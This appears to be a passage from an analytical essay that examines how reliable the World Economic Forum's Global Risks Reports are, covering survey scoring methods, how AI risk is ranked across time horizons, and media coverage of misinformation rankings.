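Scoring one edition by hand depends heavily on the scorer's judgement. The most ambitious attempt at a more systematic assessment is a preprint, *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases and low predictive capacity*. It analyses the wording of the reports from 2006 to 2024 and compares the likelihoods they gave with historical shocks. Its abstract reports "consistent misalignment across most risk categories".

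That is a serious finding, and like the cases above, it points to a weak track record. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on details missing from the abstract: which record of shocks was used, how close a match had to be, any figures by category, and whether the likelihoods were generally too high or too low.

Two features of the Forum's data make it difficult to compare past rankings with later events. The Forum stopped asking about likelihood after the 2021 edition, so a study that runs to 2024 needs a substitute measure for the last three years. The likelihood estimates also cover ten years, so even at the end of 2026, only editions published up to 2016 can be checked against the full period. A study that compares ten-year likelihoods with shocks year by year may find misalignment even in good forecasts, because a sound estimate for a decade need not jump in the year a shock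 occurs.

The preprint's other results concern the reports' text more than the survey. Compared with the survey responses, the text overemphasizes economic matters and underemphasizes environmental and social ones. Over time, the text also became more technical and increasingly presented global risks as problems for regulators instead of occasions for deeper change. The first result partly vindicates the respondents, because the text played down their environmental worries. The second is a political criticism that doesn't depend on how accurate the rankings were.

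Costola and colleagues treated the Forum's risks as a network of public concerns. They matched each risk in the 2007–2019 top fives to Google search topics, and used search volume from January 2004 to August 2019 to measure how worried people were. They then estimated how far a surprise rise in concern about one category, such as geopolitics, helped to explain later changes in concern about the others. On average, these spillovers accounted for about half of the error in forecasting concern about each category six months ahead.

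Shocks to concern about economic, geopolitical and societal risks also tended to spill over to measures such as unemployment and industrial production more than the reverse. Perceptions of risk may therefore carry useful information about the economy, or even affect it. But the study assumes that people search for a risk because they are worried about it, not just out of curiosity or for homework. It measures the public's attention, not the opinions of the Forum's respondents, and it takes the top-five lists as given without checking whether the listed events happened.

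### The Forum's own reviews

Bolgar's 2015 article is the Forum's most direct claim to a good record. Bolgar writes that the report "was never intended as a crystal ball" and then gives examples of "concerns that have come to pass". The examples include asset prices and oil, but the strongest is fiscal crises, which were among the top five risks every year from 2009. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed €273 billion in bailouts between 2010 and 2011.

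The warning came before the bailouts, and in the 2009 edition the World Economic Forum correctly expected spending on rescue packages to strain public finances. It was less accurate about which countries were at risk. Among those already running high deficits, it named the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Australia, but none of the three countries that needed the bailouts.

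Other examples would be hard to get wrong because, as the article acknowledges, floods and extreme weather occur somewhere every year. Storms and flooding were the top two risks by likelihood in 2011, and the article matches them to Hurricane Irene and to floods in Thailand and Australia. The only failed warning it discusses concerns China, and it omits the pandemic rankings of 2007 and 2008. Selected examples can show that some warnings came true, but calculating a hit rate would require checking every entry in every top five.

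For the 20th edition in 2025, the World Economic Forum calculated each current risk's average place in the ten-year rankings across the whole series, and how much that place had varied. These figures show how steady opinion has been, but not whether the rankings were accurate, because respondents could misjudge a risk in the same way every year.

For extreme weather, the review offers a measure from outside the survey: the cost per event, which has risen by nearly 77% after inflation over five decades. The risk has ranked in the top six since 2014. Costs also rise when people build more in exposed places, so the increase supports the ranking only roughly, but it is better evidence than comparing survey opinions with each other.

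The review's treatment of war is less convincing. It says that high long-term concern about conflict has "unfortunately been validated" by the invasion of Ukraine and other wars, but doesn't mention that this concern had dropped out of the top ranks by 2020. It also suggests that armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh between 2010 and 2011 partly because of the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011. If those years refer to editions of the report, as they do elsewhere in the review, the war can't have influenced the ranking, because the 2011 edition was published in January.

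Some of the historical ranks also do not match the original reports. The review ranks biodiversity loss 37th in 2009, when the Forum assessed only 36 risks. The Forum presumably had to rearrange the old lists to fit the current one, and the review would be easier to check if it explained how.

The World Economic Forum (2025) compares the two-year outlook from 2023 with its findings for 2025. This is a good practice, and it led the Forum to admit that respondents had overlooked armed conflict. But because it checks one survey against a later one, it would not reveal a danger that respondents missed both times.

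## What the rankings of AI risks show

In the 2026 edition, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked eighth among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, with 4% of the selections. It ranked 30th in the two-year outlook and fifth in the ten-year outlook. Largely the same people answered all three questions within the same six weeks, so a reader can cite the same survey as evidence that leaders are alarmed about AI or that they hardly think about it.

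### Three places from one survey

Different scoring methods could explain why AI ranks eighth on the one-year list but 30th on the two-year list, even though a crisis in 2026 would fall within both periods. The one-year list counts first choices, while the two-year list averages everyone's ratings. A small, very worried group can therefore raise a risk's position much more on the one-year list.

Suppose 100 people answer both questions. Four choose AI as the risk most likely to cause a crisis and rate its severity 7. The other 96 choose something else and rate AI 3, so AI's average severity score is (4 × 7 + 96 × 3) / 100 = 3.16. Nobody chooses pollution, but everyone rates its severity 4, so its average is 4.00. AI therefore ranks above pollution as the most likely cause of a crisis but below it on severity. If the less worried people kept rating AI 3, more than a quarter of the group would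 have to rate it 7 for its severity score to exceed pollution's.

The real figures follow the same pattern as the example. Only about 1% of respondents chose pollution, yet it ranked ninth over two years, while AI ranked 30th with a severity score of 3.50. The example assumes that the people who chose AI also rated it highest. This is likely, but it cannot be confirmed from the published totals.

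AI's ten-year score of 5.28 is too high for a small group to explain. If the less worried respondents still rated AI 3, 57% of the sample would have to rate it 7 to reach that average. More plausibly, most respondents rated AI higher for the longer period. Its fifth place in the ten-year ranking therefore reflects widespread concern in the Forum's network, whereas its eighth place for 2026 depends on the answers of about 50 people.

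### The gap between the two outlooks

Respondents to the 2026 survey gave AI one rating for the next two years, which placed it 30th, and another for the next ten, which placed it fifth. Because both ratings come from the same survey, the 25-place gap does not show a change over time, but the World Economic Forum's press release can be read that way. It uses the phrase "AI anxiety soars" and describes AI as "climbing" from 30th to fifth.

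The ranks changed very little from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Risks on list | AI over two years | AI over ten years | Places between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th | 23 |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th | 25 |
| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th | 25 |

AI gained one place in each outlook between 2025 and 2026, and the gap between them stayed the same. The Forum's one-year count was better evidence of growing anxiety. In 2025 AI was outside the top ten, so it drew at most about 2% of the picks. A year later it drew 4% on the same question. Concern about an AI crisis in the coming year probably grew, but only about one respondent in 25 chose AI in 2026.

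Some news reports also describe differences between the lists as movement. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) says misinformation ranks fifth for 2026 and then "rise[s] to second place" in the two-year outlook. The 2026 ranking counts first choices, while the two-year ranking averages ratings, so the difference is even less of a trend than the AI "climb".

The ranks also don't show how close the scores are. In the two-year outlook, disruptions to critical infrastructure rank 22nd with a score of 3.69, 0.19 above AI in 30th. In the ten-year outlook, societal polarization ranks ninth with 5.12, 0.16 below AI in fifth. If the other scores stayed the same, a change of 0.2 in AI's score could move it up about eight places in the two-year list or down about four in the ten-year list.

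Almost every risk scores higher over ten years than over two. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only exception in 2026, and the World Economic Forum found no exceptions in 2025. The score for economic downturn, for example, rises from 4.09 to 4.31, but its rank falls from 11th to 24th because other scores rise more.

Any danger is more likely to cause harm over a longer period. If a serious AI accident had a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. A respondent who believed this could rate AI higher over ten years than over two without expecting the technology to become more dangerous.

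AI's score rises by 1.78 points, much more than the scores for societal polarization (0.47) and economic downturn (0.22). Respondents evidently expect most of the harm from AI to come later. But biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse has the largest increase in score, and moves up 24 places, from 26th to second. AI has the largest increase only in rank, moving up 25 places.

A question added in 2026 about the outlook for each category of risk gives a calmer picture. For technology, 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook over the next two years, and 18% expected one over the next ten. The Forum singled out the ten-year figure as unusually positive compared with other categories. People can expect serious harm from AI and still be fairly optimistic about technology as a whole, but "soars" is a poor summary of those views.

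### Volatile technology ranks, steady AI ranks

In its review of 20 editions, the World Economic Forum found that perceptions of long-term technological risks had been "among the most volatile." It took this as a warning that technology could bring unexpected dangers, but acknowledged that the current technological risks are relatively new to the list.

Changes to the category probably account for part of the volatility. In 2006 it covered nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", none of which has its own entry today. AI has had a separate entry only since 2024. The nearest entry in the 2022 edition was "Adverse tech advances", which the World Economic Forum lists eighth among risks over a ten-year horizon. That entry covered much more than AI, so its ranking isn't comparable with the later rankings for AI.

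AI's ranks have changed little across the three editions that list it separately, which does not fit a simple version of the argument that ranks follow the news. When AI slipped from 29th to 31st in the two-year outlook, the World Economic Forum noted that companies and individuals had adopted AI on a large scale that year, and warned against complacency. Heavy coverage of new AI products evidently did not make respondents rate the near-term danger above other dangers, though coverage of a large accident might.

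### What the AI entry covers

The definition of the AI risk is very broad, covering negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It would include both a faulty hiring program and a loss of control to AI systems, which the World Economic Forum calls the "ultimate threat to societies". One respondent may be thinking about loneliness among people who use AI companions and another about human extinction, but each gives a single rating to the same entry.

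Many of the harms in the Forum's chapter on AI also belong under other entries:

| Possible harm from AI | Other entry that covers it | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos and news | Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Automated hacking and fraud | Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Battlefield errors and rapid escalation | State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
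| Job losses | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13th | 14th |
| Help with designing bioweapons | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |

The definition of unemployment mentions displacement by automation, but the definitions do not specify whether respondents should count such job losses under unemployment, AI, or both.

The overlap between the AI and misinformation entries can split the vote on the single-choice question, because a person worried about AI-made propaganda has to choose between them. In the severity ratings, the same person can give both a 7, so AI's score drops only if people deliberately leave out harms they have counted under another entry.

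The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see the risks as "still relatively distant", or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first means that respondents are not very worried about AI in the near term, and the second means that they are worried but counted that worry under other risks. The Forum infers both explanations from the rank itself, which is consistent with either.

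The ten-year outlook uses the same entries and definitions, so the same overlap should lower AI's rank there too, yet AI ranks fifth. The difference is therefore probably due more to respondents expecting AI's harms to come later than to overlap. Overlap could still matter more in the short term if respondents expect today's AI harms to fit existing categories and later ones, such as loss of control, to need their own.

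Little published criticism addresses the AI rankings specifically. The problems with first choices, time horizons and overlapping entries follow from the Forum's questions, definitions and scores, so readers can check them without knowing the respondents' motives.

### Executives who put AI first

AI ranks much higher in some countries in the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS), the Forum's separate survey of business leaders. Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam named it most often as a threat to their country over the next two years. It was in the top five in 20 of the 116 economies, including the United States, where it came fourth.

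These results cover a similar period to the GRPS two-year outlook, where AI ranks 30th, but the Forum counts choices instead of averaging ratings, much as it does for the one-year list. A risk can come first if many people include it among their five choices, even if everyone else thinks it trivial. A German manager may also see AI as a serious threat to German industry and still think other risks will do more damage worldwide.

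Countries where more people use AI do not always rank it as a greater risk. According to the World Economic Forum, 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, compared with 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Yet AI ranked second in Ghana, third in Rwanda and fifth in Kenya, while it was missing from the top five in Canada, Britain, France and Japan.

The risk ranked first in a country is weak evidence of a settled national view. The survey averages about 95 respondents per economy, and the published country tables rank the top five risks without giving vote counts. Executives in Germany put labour and talent shortages first in the previous year's EOS, but a year later that risk was no longer in the German top five. Recruitment may also differ between countries, since the Forum works with local partners. It lists Dynata, a commercial survey company, for Germany and Kuwait University for Kuwait.

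### The dispute over misinformation

The survey's best-known technology result is that misinformation and disinformation ranked first in the two-year outlook in both 2024 and 2025. Some coverage recast this as a result about AI. Chan's Associated Press article on the 2024 ranking was titled *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*. John Ivison, a columnist for GZERO Media, joked that the survey ranks "hobgoblins" but also described the top threat as AI-powered misinformation.

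Those descriptions mixed up the list for the coming year with the list for the next two years. In a chart of the top risks for 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked an entry labelled "AI misinformation" second. The top entry on the two-year list was "Misinformation and disinformation", which covered false information from any source. AI had a separate entry on that list, ranked 29th.

The Free Press Journal's *The Unbearable Risk of Misinformation* (2024) raises the objection that ranking false information above every other danger can seem far-fetched when the world has just had its hottest temperatures in 125,000 years.

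When misinformation ranked first again in 2025, the World Economic Forum said this was because false information makes other leading risks worse, including armed conflict and extreme weather, and because AI tools have made it easier to produce and harder to recognise. It also said that concern had stayed high after a year with many elections.

Whether this answers the objection depends on how respondents count indirect harm. If false claims delay preparations for a heatwave, some of the deaths could count towards misinformation as well as extreme weather. A respondent who counts harm this way will rate misinformation very high, because false information can worsen almost any crisis. But the same reasoning should raise the score for AI, which produces some of the false content and could worsen many other crises. The low two-year ranks for AI suggest that respondents did not apply this reasoning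 consistently.

Much of the evidence the World Economic Forum cites in the 2026 edition is also about worry. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, 58% of people were concerned about telling true from false news online, up from 54% in 2018. In British research, 87% were concerned that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) would affect elections. The Forum also lists recent elections in which fabricated content circulated, including those in India, Ireland and Argentina. These cases show that voters faced fake material, but not how many changed their vote because of it.

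The two years covered by the 2024 ranking are over, but the Forum never defined an outcome that would show whether the top-ranked risk belonged in first place. It now describes deepfakes in the 2024 elections as "still a relatively new phenomenon", which is much milder than the language in the headlines of January 2024.

Others have treated the ranking as a finding about the world. *Disinformation in 2024 was rife, and it's likely to bring more risks* (Trijsburg, 2025), published by the University of Melbourne, opens with "It's official". It also mentions Meta's decision to end third-party fact-checking, announced only days before the 2025 report. That decision may well have made misinformation worse, but it came too late to influence the survey. The ranking shows only that the Forum's respondents gave misinformation the highest average rating.

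### Forecasts that later events can test

Respondents answered the 2026 survey in August and September 2025, so the rankings cannot reflect AI developments in 2026. If respondents gave AI a low two-year rating because its dangers seemed distant, their ratings depended partly on how fast they expected the technology to improve. The severity scores cannot show whether they expected too little or too much improvement, because respondents were not asked for a date or a level of ability.

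The 2026 report contains forecasts that later events can test, but they are in its text, not its survey. The World Economic Forum cites one estimate that the world will gain a net 78 million jobs by 2030 as companies adopt AI. It cites another that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and raise unemployment there to between 10% and 20%. Employment statistics will eventually show which estimate was closer. If the Forum had asked its respondents for the probabilities of outcomes like these, their answers could be checked against the same statistics. Quantum experts answered a question of this kind in a 2024 survey that the Forum also cites, and 53% of them saw at least a 50% chance that, within a decade, a quantum computer could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, within 24 hours.
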